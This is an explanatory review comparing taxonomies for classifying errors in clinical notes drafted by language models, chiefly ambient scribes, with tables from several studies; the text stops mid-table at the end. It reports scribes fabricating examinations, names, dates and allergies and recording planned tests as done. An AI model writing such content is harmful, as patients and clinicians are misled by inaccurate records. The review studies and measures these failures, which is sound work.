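# Taxonomies of errors in model-generated clinical documentation

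## What there is to classify in a model-written clinical note

Clinical documentation is the written record of a patient's care. Clinicians used to type or dictate nearly all of it, but large language models now write first drafts of some of it. These drafts contain mistakes, including text with no basis in the consultation, altered facts, and omissions of things the doctor and patient settled. An error taxonomy sorts these mistakes into classes so that researchers can count them and judge which kinds could hurt someone.

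Much of the research concerns the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology, describes the usual sequence. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript with each turn labelled by speaker. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes with material from the patient's electronic record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft before it enters the record. The same recording can also yield a referral letter or a plain-language summary for the patient.

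Models draft other documents from text. For a discharge summary, which tells the next clinician what happened during a hospital stay, that text is the chart. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 100 emergency visits and treated the emergency clinician's original note as correct. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* studied discharge instructions, the sheet a patient takes home.

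Consultation notes commonly follow the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). The subjective part covers what the patient reports, including the complaint, its history, past illnesses and social circumstances. Examination findings and test results go under objective, the diagnosis under assessment, and further tests, treatment and follow-up under plan. *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) presents 57 mock British consultations between clinicians and actors, and one of the notes is a terse example of the format. It opens with six weeks of poor hearing in the left ear, with no discharge, fever, itching or pain. The examination entry is "Looks well, not in pain". The impression is that impacted wax needs to be ruled out, and the plan is a face-to-face appointment in five days.

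The headings are less fixed than this suggests. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, a collection of 207 simulated American encounters with notes, point out that there is no universal standard. Past medical history may have its own heading in one note and be part of the general history in another. Length varies even more. An ACI-Bench note is about two-fifths as long as its conversation, while the therapists' notes in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) contain about one word for every thirteen spoken. Any good note therefore leaves out most of what people said, so a taxonomy needs a rule for which omissions count as errors.

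### An error is a mismatch between the note and a source

A reviewer can tell whether "abdomen soft" is an error only by comparing it with the source, the material the note is supposed to reflect.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found that two of them had written physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included an examination section describing the rash. The section reads well, and a reader would need the conversation to know that no examination took place.

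The table gives the basic terms. All the examples but the last come from that census of scribe notes. The last comes from *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), which compared 49 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the visits.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Content in the note for which the source gives no support | The note has the symptoms disturbing the patient's sleep; nobody mentioned sleep |
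| Omission | Information in the source that the note should contain and does not | The clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis; the note has the advice and no diagnosis |
| Distortion | Content that the source does mention but the note alters in polarity, time, certainty, value or person | The patient recalls an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of about 7.7%; the note has 7.0% |
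| Status error | A distortion of certainty, in which a plan, option or possibility appears as done or definite | The patient still has to arrange a heart tracing with reception; the note has it as performed in clinic that day |
| Misattribution | A true statement under the wrong speaker, relative or information source | The maternal grandmother's cancer appears against the mother |
| Wrong-patient detail | An identity or clinical detail that does not belong to this patient | A man who gives his name as John Smith becomes "a 32-year-old woman" |
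| Misplaced text | Correct information under a heading where a reader would not look for it | Laboratory results sit outside the laboratory section |

The terms overlap in some cases. The grandmother's cancer is both a misattribution and a distortion of person, and published schemes classify such errors differently. Many papers use "hallucination" instead of the table's "fabrication", often with a wider meaning. Researchers also disagree about where fabrication ends and reasonable clinical inference begins.

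### Transcript, chart or reference note

A scribe writes its note from the transcript, which contains only what people said aloud. A clinician who has looked at the patient can properly write "Looks well, not in pain" even if nothing in the transcript supports it. If a scribe writes those words from that transcript, it has made them up.

Transcripts also contain mistakes. Yim and colleagues found "hydronephrosis", a swelling of the kidney, transcribed as "high flow nephrosis", and the surname Castillo as "kastio". A reviewer who trusted the transcript would mark a correct note wrong. Transcription errors are more dangerous when the note repeats them. O'Kane and colleagues describe a dictated orthodontic record in which the patient was to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day, but the speech recogniser transcribed this as a minimum of ten minutes. A note with "ten minutes" would match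 the transcript but be wrong about the treatment, and a reviewer could catch the error only by checking the recording.

The chart, the patient's existing record, contains much that nobody says in the room, such as test results, medication lists and date of birth. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model's summary of a simulated primary care record attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control. A rater checked the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test had not yet happened. The summary's explanation was plausible, so a reader without the record would have no reason to doubt it.

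Whether the scribe itself has the chart also matters. Fox and colleagues gave their three products no patient record, and the products filled the gaps with invented names, sexes and calendar dates. At least one verified failure of any kind appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the figure is 24.8%. The chart cannot show what happened in the consultation, so it is a poor source on its own for a note about one.

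The third option is a reference note written by a human. Researchers like it because comparing two notes is quick and can be automated. Sometimes the treating clinician wrote the reference, as in PriMock57. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, specialists who had not been in the room wrote "Gold notes" from the same recording and transcript that the model received, so they did not have the advantage of having seen the patient, but they still chose what to leave out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions* defines both omission and hallucination against a reference text. Under such a rule, a true remark by the patient that the reference writer skipped is wrongly counted as a hallucination when the model includes it, and anything important that the writer forgot can never count as an omission.

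The reference notes in ACI-Bench contain some text with no basis in the conversation, even after cleaning. The encounters began as marketing demonstrations, and their writers had added imaginary record data for realism, such as a blood pressure of 124/82 that nobody measured or mentioned. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked unsupported passages, and a program deleted them. The annotators deliberately left some in, including patients' names and ages and the "type II" after "diabetes", because deleting these would have damaged the note.

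### An audit of reference notes against their own transcripts

PriMock57 and ACI-Bench are public, and researchers often score generated notes against the human notes that come with them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the census, used language models to check whether those human notes can be trusted. One model call listed facts from the transcript, each with a supporting quotation, and three further calls criticised the list. A model then compared the clinician's note with the transcript and the list, and recorded every discrepancy it found. It graded discrepancies as material if they could change the patient's understanding or management.

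All 53 PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes in the audit had at least one material discrepancy. The PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 each, and the ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1.

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Statement at odds with the transcript | 139 | 57 |
| Statement with no support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
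| Hedged statement made definite | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |

An example of the last kind is a clinician's "i think you've got a little contusion", which became a firm diagnosis in the note.

The 100% figures deserve little weight. When every note fails a test, the result mostly reflects how strict the test is, and here a single model applied a strict rubric. The same process then repaired the notes, making between 15 and 19 edits to each on average, and 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed its strictest checks. PriMock57 notes are also short by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. They average 161 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 490 in ACI-Bench, for conversations of similar length. Fox and colleagues tested the model that extracts the facts on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of 650 known facts. This is good evidence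 that the model can find what is in a transcript, but weaker evidence that it can identify which omissions would matter to a doctor. Fox and colleagues also build evaluation tools commercially, and they use the 100% figures to argue for building a new benchmark.

Human reviewers have found similar problems, which makes the general result believable. In Weiner and colleagues' 49 visits, nearly half the notes referred to information or observations the reviewers could not verify from the transcript, and most of the issues patients raised were missing. The same paper cites an earlier study in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 outpatient visits. The researchers counted 455 findings that the physicians had failed to document and 181 that they had documented falsely, or about six per visit. The model audit used different rules, so the closeness to its 7.1 may be luck, but the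 order of magnitude is the same. A study that uses the clinician's note as its reference standard probably counts several of the clinician's errors per note as the scribe's.

### Why a quality score cannot replace a taxonomy

Many evaluations of scribes report a quality score but no error classes. The usual instrument is the PDQI-9, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. A rater scores the note from 1 to 5 on each item (up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent), for a total between 9 and 45.

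Such a total can rank notes but doesn't identify their errors. Reddy and colleagues, whose study HealthDay (2026) reported, compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers on a modified version with a maximum of 50. On a case of acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. These averages don't show whether the scribes dropped the warning signs, invented an examination or just wrote badly. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* added an item called "free from hallucination", on which the notes averaged 3.5 out of 5, but that score doesn't show what the software made up.

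Notes with serious faults can also receive high ratings. The notes in Weiner and colleagues' study averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, although nearly half contained unverifiable material. In their review, O'Kane and colleagues found that averaged ratings did not consistently correspond to clinical safety.

Two raters may not give the same note the same PDQI-9 score. Weiner and colleagues describe the instrument as valid and highly reliable, based on its developers' work. But in a 2017 study cited in Fox and colleagues' census, Walker and colleagues collected two ratings for each of 220 emergency department notes and found a correlation of only 0.07 between the raters' totals, which is almost no relation. Walker's raters had no training in the instrument and saw only the note. One of them gave every note a 4 for accuracy, objecting that it was impossible to judge without having been at the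 consultation. Training might well have raised the correlation, but raters would still need a source to check the note against before they could judge its accuracy.

Raters agree more consistently on narrower questions. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* checked the documented questions and examination steps of 180 emergency encounters against audio recordings and direct observation, and reported 92% to 98% agreement between raters. Percentage agreement is a less strict measure than a correlation, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, two people can more easily agree on whether a doctor listened to a patient's chest than on whether a note is "synthesized".

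### The four parts of a counting method

To report an error rate, a study needs a denominator, a way to grade seriousness, and a rule for how sure a reviewer must be before counting a suspected error, as well as a list of error classes. Fox and colleagues' census of scribes spells out all of these, so it can serve as the example.

Its main classes are omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Addition corresponds roughly to fabrication in the table above, and wrong output to distortion.

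The **unit of counting** is the denominator of a rate, which may be notes, note sentences, transcript sentences, claims, required elements or errors. The census found 618 verified failures in 565 notes, but only 177 of the notes had any. Some failures were the same mistake found by different searches, and one grouping reduces the 618 to about 265 distinct errors. Some studies need two units. O'Kane and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. An invented sentence exists only in the note and a missing fact only in the transcript, so the two rates have different denominators and can't meaningfully be added.

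The **severity scale** grades the harm an error caused or could cause. The census has three grades: critical for an error that would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting for one that weakens the record, and peripheral for one with no plausible consequence. Other studies use scales from patient-safety reporting, which set different boundaries between grades.

The **review standard** is the instruction that tells a reviewer when a suspected error counts. Papers describe it least often of anything on the list, yet it can matter the most. In the census, the reviewers were language models instructed to reject any suspected error they could defensibly explain away. On a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, one reviewing model upheld 9.3% under that instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, using the same notes and transcripts.

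## The main classification schemes compared

Nearly all schemes for classifying errors in model-written notes have a class for omissions, but they differ on most other errors. Suppose a patient reports swollen knees and the note says that she denies any swelling. This is a hallucination in one scheme and a wrong output in another, and in a third its class depends on how the physician filling in the form interprets the question. A correct fact in the wrong section counts as an error in some schemes, while others have no class for it.

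The schemes differ partly because their developers had different goals. A scribe company was testing its own prompts, a patient-safety group wanted categories that would also work for chatbots, and a health system needed a form that its doctors would complete.

### Hallucination as one broad class

CREOLA is an error scheme and labelling platform from Tortus, a company that makes an ambient scribe. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus at the time, describe it in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). They use "hallucination" for any text in the note that the transcript does not support. Reviewers classify each hallucination as one of four types.

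| Type of hallucination | Definition | Note sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information with no evidence in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | The note negates a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes in topics unrelated to the context | 33 |
| Causality | The note gives a cause for a condition without explicit support | 20 |

Omissions are instead grouped by whether they concern the current problem, the patient's background (past illnesses, medication, allergies, family and social history), or the explanations and plan.

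The counts come from 18 experiments on 25 consultations each. GPT-4 wrote the notes in most experiments, using a different prompt or sequence of steps each time. The team recruited 50 doctors at £5 a note, and two doctors checked each note. They checked each of the 12,999 note sentences for evidence in the transcript, then searched the 49,590 transcript sentences for clinically relevant information missing from the notes. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The final counts were 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones.

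These totals combine 18 experiments, so they don't describe any single scribe. The experiments include set-ups that Tortus tried and rejected, one in which the model had to repair a deliberately bad note, and one in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves. If each experiment had 25 notes, as the paper's total of 450 implies, clinicians wrote 25 of them.

The four types also do not cover a wrong dose, date or relative. If the patient says 7.7% and the note has 7.0%, a reviewer has to call the sentence a hallucination because the transcript does not support it, and fabrication is the only type that fits. The 82 fabrications may therefore include altered facts as well as invented ones.

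Splitting errors into inaccuracy, omission and fabrication seems to solve this. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to the first ward round record that a senior physician writes about a patient. DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 each wrote one for each of 256 patients with acute poisoning, using the earlier notes in the chart. Three senior emergency physicians compared these and the original records with the same notes, without knowing who or what had written them.

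| Mean errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omission | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Fabrication | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Zhu and colleagues chose "fabrication" over "hallucination" because they thought it more precise. But their definition covers any content that the chart directly contradicts or that nobody can trace to it. Inaccuracy covers mistakes in handling existing information, such as a misattributed laboratory value or an incorrect date. The definitions overlap, because a wrong date also contradicts the chart. They probably mean that an existing fact recorded wrongly is an inaccuracy and a false event or finding is a fabrication, but two reviewers could easily disagree on a case like the swollen knees.

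A scheme for checking whether a summary is faithful does not easily fit some errors in a senior physician's record. The record is supposed to contain new judgements, so some of its errors are bad decisions rather than failures to reflect a source. For example, one published case of fabrication is an order for first-level nursing care when a critically ill patient needed special-level care. One of the inaccuracies is a correct diagnosis that GPT-5.1 listed as an alternative when it should have been the main diagnosis.

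General research on language models distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Asgari and colleagues mention these terms but argue that clinical work needs finer types. Their negation type identifies one kind of contradiction, but the total for hallucinations combines it with the other types.

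### Wrong output as a class of its own

The scheme that treats invention and contradiction as separate errors comes from MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a scheme for generative AI in healthcare generally, with separate error types for the input and output stages. Using it, Hose, Handley and colleagues found 45 errors in a model's answers to 27 medical questions from patients and 66 in an AI scribe's notes of 11 simulated visits.

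Scribe researchers have mostly adopted the four output classes. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, applied them to two commercial products. A physician edited the transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines aloud to the scribe, and a medical resident read the doctor's. Two residents did this for each script and product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then searched the drafts for errors, and two reviewers classified each one.

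| Class | Definition | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model leaves out key information | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | The model adds inappropriate or irrelevant information | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | The model gives an incorrect response | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is technically correct but not appropriate in the clinical context | 4 | 15 |
| Total | | 66 | 61 |

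Product A's results exactly match those of the scribe test in Hose and colleagues' paper, with 66 errors from 11 visits, 83% of them omissions. The two papers share several authors and almost certainly use the same data, which would mean they aren't independent evidence that most scribe errors are omissions.

The definitions are loose, probably because they have to cover chatbots as well as scribes. None of them mentions a source. "Irrelevant" appears under addition and again in the name of the last class, so a true but irrelevant remark in the note could fit either class. The published example of an addition is a note in which the patient uses a medication for flare-ups, although the patient had not referred to any in a while. If the medication came up in the conversation, the error is closer to a distortion than to an invention.

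The last class also combines two unrelated problems, misplaced facts and excessive detail. An allergy under the wrong heading may be hard to find when someone needs it, while a long passage about an old injection mostly wastes the reader's time. Product B had 15 errors in this class, a quarter of its total. The paper's only example is a note that "harped on the steroid injections", so readers cannot tell how many of the 15 were misplaced facts.

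Other researchers merge categories that the MedStar scheme separates. According to Fox and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues' 2025 study of five scribes uses a single class, "commission", for both additions and wrong outputs, and another, "partially correct", that covers some omissions and some wrong outputs. The study's share of omissions is therefore not quite comparable with the share in Biro and colleagues' paper, even though both use the word "omission".

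### Subcategories from the errors themselves

Fox and colleagues' preprint census of three commercial scribes uses the four MedStar classes as its top level and adds two finer levels below them. The team took 57 consultations from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench, and wrote another 40, for a total of 142. One product supplied two notes per consultation and the other two supplied one each. One consultation was missing for two of the products, which left 565 notes.

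A language model searched every note twelve times, once for each of eleven kinds of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties. The 31.3% figure is based on the 618 failures that remained. In blind samples, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so the samples are much better evidence that the surviving errors are real than that the others were rightly rejected.

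Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells software for checking the output of AI systems. Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications* describes a no-code interface and an API through which other programs can use the service. ZenML's *LLMOps database* notes a particular focus on healthcare. Fox and colleagues disclose the commercial interest and state that they used no Composo product in the measurement. Still, a company that sells error detection has some reason to prefer a high error count, just as Tortus has some reason to prefer a low one.

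The second level of the scheme has 13 categories, which name the way in which the text went wrong. Eleven match the targeted searches:

- omission
- fabricated content
- examination findings with no examination behind them
- wrong dose or measured value
- wrong person or source
- flipped polarity (a denial for a report, or the reverse)
- left and right confused
- wrong or invented timing
- plans or possibilities written as done or definite
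- contradictions within the note
- text under the wrong heading

The other two are wrong drug or code terminology and biased or stigmatising language. The team did not search for either, so the census does not measure how common they are.

At the top level, the 618 errors divide into 207 wrong outputs, 181 additions, 143 omissions and 46 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text. The remaining 41 came from the open search, and a keyword program could not assign them to a category.

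The third level comes from the data. A program converted each error's description into numbers that represent its meaning, then grouped descriptions whose numbers were similar. This produced 17 groups and left 55 errors ungrouped. A language model then named each group and assigned it to a class.

| Subcategory | Class | Errors | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy status and medication list failures | Omission | 111 | 33 |
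| Invented name or sex | Addition | 93 | 34 |
| Stated diagnosis missing from the note | Omission | 53 | 22 |
| "Yesterday" and similar turned into a calendar date | Wrong output | 44 | 17 |
| History from a remote consultation written as an examination | Addition | 42 | 10 |
| Planned test recorded as done | Wrong output | 32 | 11 |
| Invented or reversed symptom details | Addition | 28 | 12 |
| Altered diabetes results | Wrong output | 21 | 4 |
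| Invented year for a vague onset | Wrong output | 21 | 2 |
| Advice or negative history that never came up | Addition | 20 | 8 |
| Illness under the wrong relative | Wrong output | 18 | 1 |
| Missing advice about staying off work | Omission | 16 | 8 |
| False denial of swelling or redness | Wrong output | 16 | 4 |
| Alternatives recorded as issued prescriptions or orders | Wrong output | 14 | 4 |
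| Unmeasured or corrupted values entered as vital signs | Addition | 13 | 4 |
| Retracted device recorded as applied | None | 11 | 1 |
| Urgent warning sign reduced to routine follow-up | Wrong output | 10 | 4 |

This is the most useful scheme as a list of things to look for in a note. A reviewer can check whether an examination took place at all, but would not know to do so from the category "addition". However, the right-hand column matters as much as the counts, because all 18 errors about relatives come from one consultation and one product.

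The scheme is weaker as a classification because its levels don't nest. The three groups under omission contain 180 errors, but the top-level count of omissions is 143. The top level also has 46 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text, yet no group belongs to that class. These mismatches arose because the model assigned each group to a category as a whole, regardless of how its members were classified. The researchers had planned to use the members' category when at least 60% of them shared one, but no group reached that threshold, and the median was 30%.

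The errors in the largest group share a subject, medication and allergies, rather than a kind of mistake. The group is classed as omission, but 20 of its 111 errors came from the search for fabrications. In one of these, a patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer when asked about allergies, and the note records a definite allergy to aspirin.

The count of 17 groups is not stable either. Repeating the procedure with different random starting points gave 20 and 21 groups, and other settings gave as many as 54. The 111-member group broke up under all 23 alternative settings the researchers tried.

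One group of 11 findings has no class. A clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that holds the thumb still), immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Notes from two products recorded the spica as treatment given. Fox and colleagues argue that this is neither an invention, since the clinician did mention the device, nor a flipped negative, and they present it as a failure that the published schemes cannot place. That seems too strong, because "wrong output" easily covers it. It is also a status error, because an option that the clinician abandoned appears as done. The 11 findings amount to about two distinct errors, and the judgment that no class fitted came from a single language model call that no human reviewed.

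### Four questions for the treating physician

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, needed a much quicker scheme, so they used a four-question form that took a median of 38 seconds to complete. During a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and assessed 356 of them with the form.

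| Error type | What the question asks about | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | Information the physician would have included without the AI | 64 |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed and the AI made up | 41 |
| Accidental inclusion | Inaccurate information from the visit that the AI included by accident or misattributed | 33 |
| Bias | Anything included or left out that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable or protected groups | 4 |

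An error is a hallucination if its subject never came up in the visit, and an accidental inclusion if it did. Someone who was there can sensibly be asked to judge this, and the distinction roughly separates fabrication from distortion. But the definition of an accidental inclusion, "inaccurate, real information discussed in the visit", is awkwardly worded, and a physician in a hurry may not see a false denial as real information. The published examples include a spouse's anxiety drug listed as the patient's, and heart-tracing results reported as heart ultrasound results. The paper lists these by severity, not by type, so a reader cannot tell which category the physicians chose.

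Unlike the other three categories, bias concerns the effect of an error on a group of patients. The question explicitly allows for both inclusions and omissions, so a biased omission counts as both a bias and an omission.

The physicians worked from memory, without a transcript, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. They judged omissions by their own documentation habits, so two doctors who saw the same patient and read the same draft could legitimately give different answers if one always records supplements and the other never does.

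The counts also exclude errors that physicians rated 0 on a 0-to-5 scale of potential harm. The results table combines these with "no concerns", and the 41 hallucinations all have ratings of 1 or more. One of the paper's examples of a zero-rated error is advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave, which would be a fabrication under almost any other scheme.

### Where three errors land

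Three short cases show how the schemes compare. In the first, a flipped denial from the census, the patient reports inflamed knees but the note records that the patient denied swelling and redness. The other two are invented. In one, the note of a telephone call records a soft abdomen, which nobody mentioned. In the other, a patient's penicillin allergy appears only under social history.

The placements follow from the written definitions. Where the wording leaves room for doubt, the table gives the likeliest answer first.

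| Scheme | Flipped denial | Invented examination | Misplaced allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues (CREOLA) | Hallucination: negation | Hallucination: fabrication | No class |
| Hose and colleagues; Biro and colleagues | Wrong output | Addition | Irrelevant or misplaced text |
| Fox and colleagues | Wrong output: flipped polarity | Addition: examination findings with no examination | Irrelevant or misplaced text: wrong heading |
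| Taylor and colleagues | Accidental inclusion, or hallucination | Hallucination | No class |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fabrication, or inaccuracy | Fabrication | Inaccuracy, if anything |

The invented examination is the only error that the schemes treat in much the same way, though under three different names. Even that agreement depends on choosing an easy case. In the census, the false examinations were mostly history that the scribe had rewritten as examination findings. The rash from the telephone call, for instance, came up in the visit, so one of the Davis physicians could reasonably tick "accidental inclusion". A CREOLA reviewer would find evidence of the rash in the transcript and might accept the sentence.

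If a patient denies swelling but the note reports it, a CREOLA reviewer might classify the error as fabrication rather than negation, because the note does not negate anything in the ordinary sense. Fox and colleagues' category covers both this error and the reverse, in which the note denies a symptom the patient reported.

CREOLA's review method has no category for the misplaced allergy. The transcript supports the sentence about penicillin, so it isn't a hallucination, and the allergy appears somewhere in the note, so it isn't an omission. A Davis physician might report an omission after not finding the allergy in the usual place, but that would depend on how the physician happened to read the note. Fox and colleagues also cite an annotation scheme by Ben Abacha and colleagues (2023) that ties each omission to a required location. Under that scheme, the error counts as an omission because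 the allergy is missing from the allergy list.

### One label for an error that fits two classes

Most of these studies give each error exactly one label. In Biro and colleagues' study, two reviewers classified each error separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. In CREOLA, the counts for the four types add up to the 191 hallucinated sentences, so each sentence has one type even if it contains two different mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' averages for the three classes also add up to their totals. None of the published definitions gives an order of priority, so reviewers have to decide which aspect of an error matters most.

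In another case from the census, a patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the medication list in the note instead has nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody mentioned. This could count as two errors, the omission of ibuprofen and the addition of nifedipine. It could equally count as one wrong output, because the scribe replaced one drug name with another. The MedStar definitions permit either reading, and the choice changes both the number of errors and their classes.

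CREOLA's procedure tends to count a substitution error twice. If a note lists nifedipine where the transcript has ibuprofen, a reviewer checking the note against the transcript marks the nifedipine as a hallucination, and a reviewer checking the transcript against the note marks the ibuprofen as an omission. Both marks are correct, but the single error counts toward both the study's hallucination rate and its omission rate.

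In the census, each finding has one top-level class, but the same error can appear under several classes because the twelve searches ran separately and the team did not merge their results. For example, an invented blood test could turn up in both the search for fabrications and the search for plans written as done. This is largely why there are far fewer distinct errors than findings. Grouping findings that a single correction would fix gives an estimate of 265 distinct errors, and a cruder grouping by similar wording gives between 352 and 529.

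The four questions on Taylor and colleagues' form are independent, so one mistake can lead to two ticks. But a note with five omissions gets the same single tick as a note with one.

Giving each error a single label has the advantage that the shares add up to 100%, so a reader can compare two products at a glance. Biro and colleagues found that the mix of errors differed between their two scribes. The difference is probably real, because the same reviewers classified both sets and any labelling habits applied to both. Comparisons between studies are less reliable because different reviewers may label the same errors differently. A team that tends to call substitutions "wrong output" will report fewer omissions than a team that splits each one into two errors, even if the notes are identical. Allowing several labels per error would keep more information, provided that the study also reported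 the number of distinct errors, since the class totals would exceed it.

### Sorting by cause or by clinical risk

All the schemes so far mainly describe what is wrong with the text and do not explain how the errors arose. This includes CREOLA's causality type, which covers invented medical causes, such as a symptom blamed on a drug when nobody in the consultation made that link. In their *AI Scribes* editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) ask about the causes of errors separately, after asking what types of error scribes make and whether these have clinical consequences.

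Other schemes for medical AI sort errors by presumed cause. Their classes include faulty reasoning and cognitive biases that researchers study in doctors, such as anchoring, which means sticking to a first impression despite later information. The thumb spica error could be anchoring, since the software kept the first device despite the correction, or the speech recogniser may have missed the words that retracted the spica.

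The note alone does not show what caused the error. In the census, one of the two products that recorded the spica worked from a text transcript, so mishearing cannot explain its error. The other worked from an audio recording, so mishearing remains possible. Two notes with the same mistake may therefore belong in different classes under a scheme based on causes, and a reviewer with only the notes and the transcript would have to guess. Calling the error "anchoring" adds little, because the word describes a tendency in human judgement and there is no evidence that the software fails in the same way.

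Evidence about the causes of errors has to come from comparisons. In the census, all 53 missing diagnoses came from one product, across 22 consultations and both of its note templates, which suggests that the cause is how that product builds its notes. Deliberately changing a system gives better evidence. Asgari and colleagues compared a set-up in which GPT-4 wrote the note directly with one in which it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript. With the extraction step, hallucinations rose from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235, over 25 notes for each set-up. The prompts may have differed in other ways, but this is stronger evidence about where errors arise than any label a reviewer could attach to a finished note.

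The MedStar scheme partly addresses causes through its input stage, which separates errors in what the model receives from errors in what it writes. For a scribe, this could distinguish a misheard drug name from a drug the model made up. However, Hose and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on output errors, so its value for tracing problems back to the input has not yet been shown.

Asgari and colleagues classify every error by clinical risk, as major or minor, as well as by type. Most of the other studies also grade harm separately from type, although Biro and colleagues report no harm grades. The two judgements need to stay separate because errors of the same type can have very different consequences, as when one fabrication is an invented remark about sleep and another is an invented aspirin allergy.

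Counting errors by severity gives a clinic some idea of how worried to be, but doesn't show whether the software is losing patients' answers or inventing them. In *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues (2026) used 100 simulated cases to test software that takes a patient's history before the appointment. The history fully matched the reference in 87 cases. Across all 100, they found 58 discrepancies in individual fields, including 28 of medium severity and none of high severity.

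## Fabrication and its border with clinical inference

A statement in a note is a fabrication if nothing in the source supports it. Most disagreements about fabrication are about what counts as support. Doctors put what patients tell them into medical terms, so even a good note contains many words that nobody said, but at some point the rewording adds a new claim.

The definition becomes more exact if the reviewer compares each statement with the source plus general knowledge, meaning facts about words, drugs and the body that hold for any patient. A statement is supported if it follows from these, a distortion if they contradict it, and a fabrication if they do neither. For example, if a patient's name was inaudible and the model invented one, the invented name is a fabrication.

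### Unsupported and contradicted statements

Language-model research calls unsupported statements extrinsic hallucinations and contradicted statements intrinsic hallucinations. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, trace the terms to a 2020 study of summarization by Maynez and colleagues. A reviewer can prove a contradiction with one line of the transcript. Showing that a statement is unsupported takes longer and leaves more room for doubt, because the reviewer has to read the whole source and find nothing that supports it.

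In practice, annotators have trouble separating unsupported facts from contradicted ones. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for marking errors in hospital summaries, with nine labels for unsupported facts, one for contradicted facts and one for false medical statements. One of its examples of an unsupported condition is a summary that reports no blood clots in the leg when the ultrasound had found one, which is a contradiction. Annotators who were unsure between two labels also had to choose the one higher on the list, and "contradicted fact" is tenth of eleven. The study therefore probably undercounts contradictions.

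### Five cases

Vachhani and colleagues present a consultation and the note a model wrote from it. A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen for his knee almost every day for six months. The doctor presses on his abdomen, stops the ibuprofen, starts him on a drug to protect his stomach and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The patient asks whether it is serious, and the doctor says they will need to do some tests.

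The first four cases in the table come from this consultation. The last, the telephone call about a rash, comes from the census of scribe notes.

| Case | Source | Note | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
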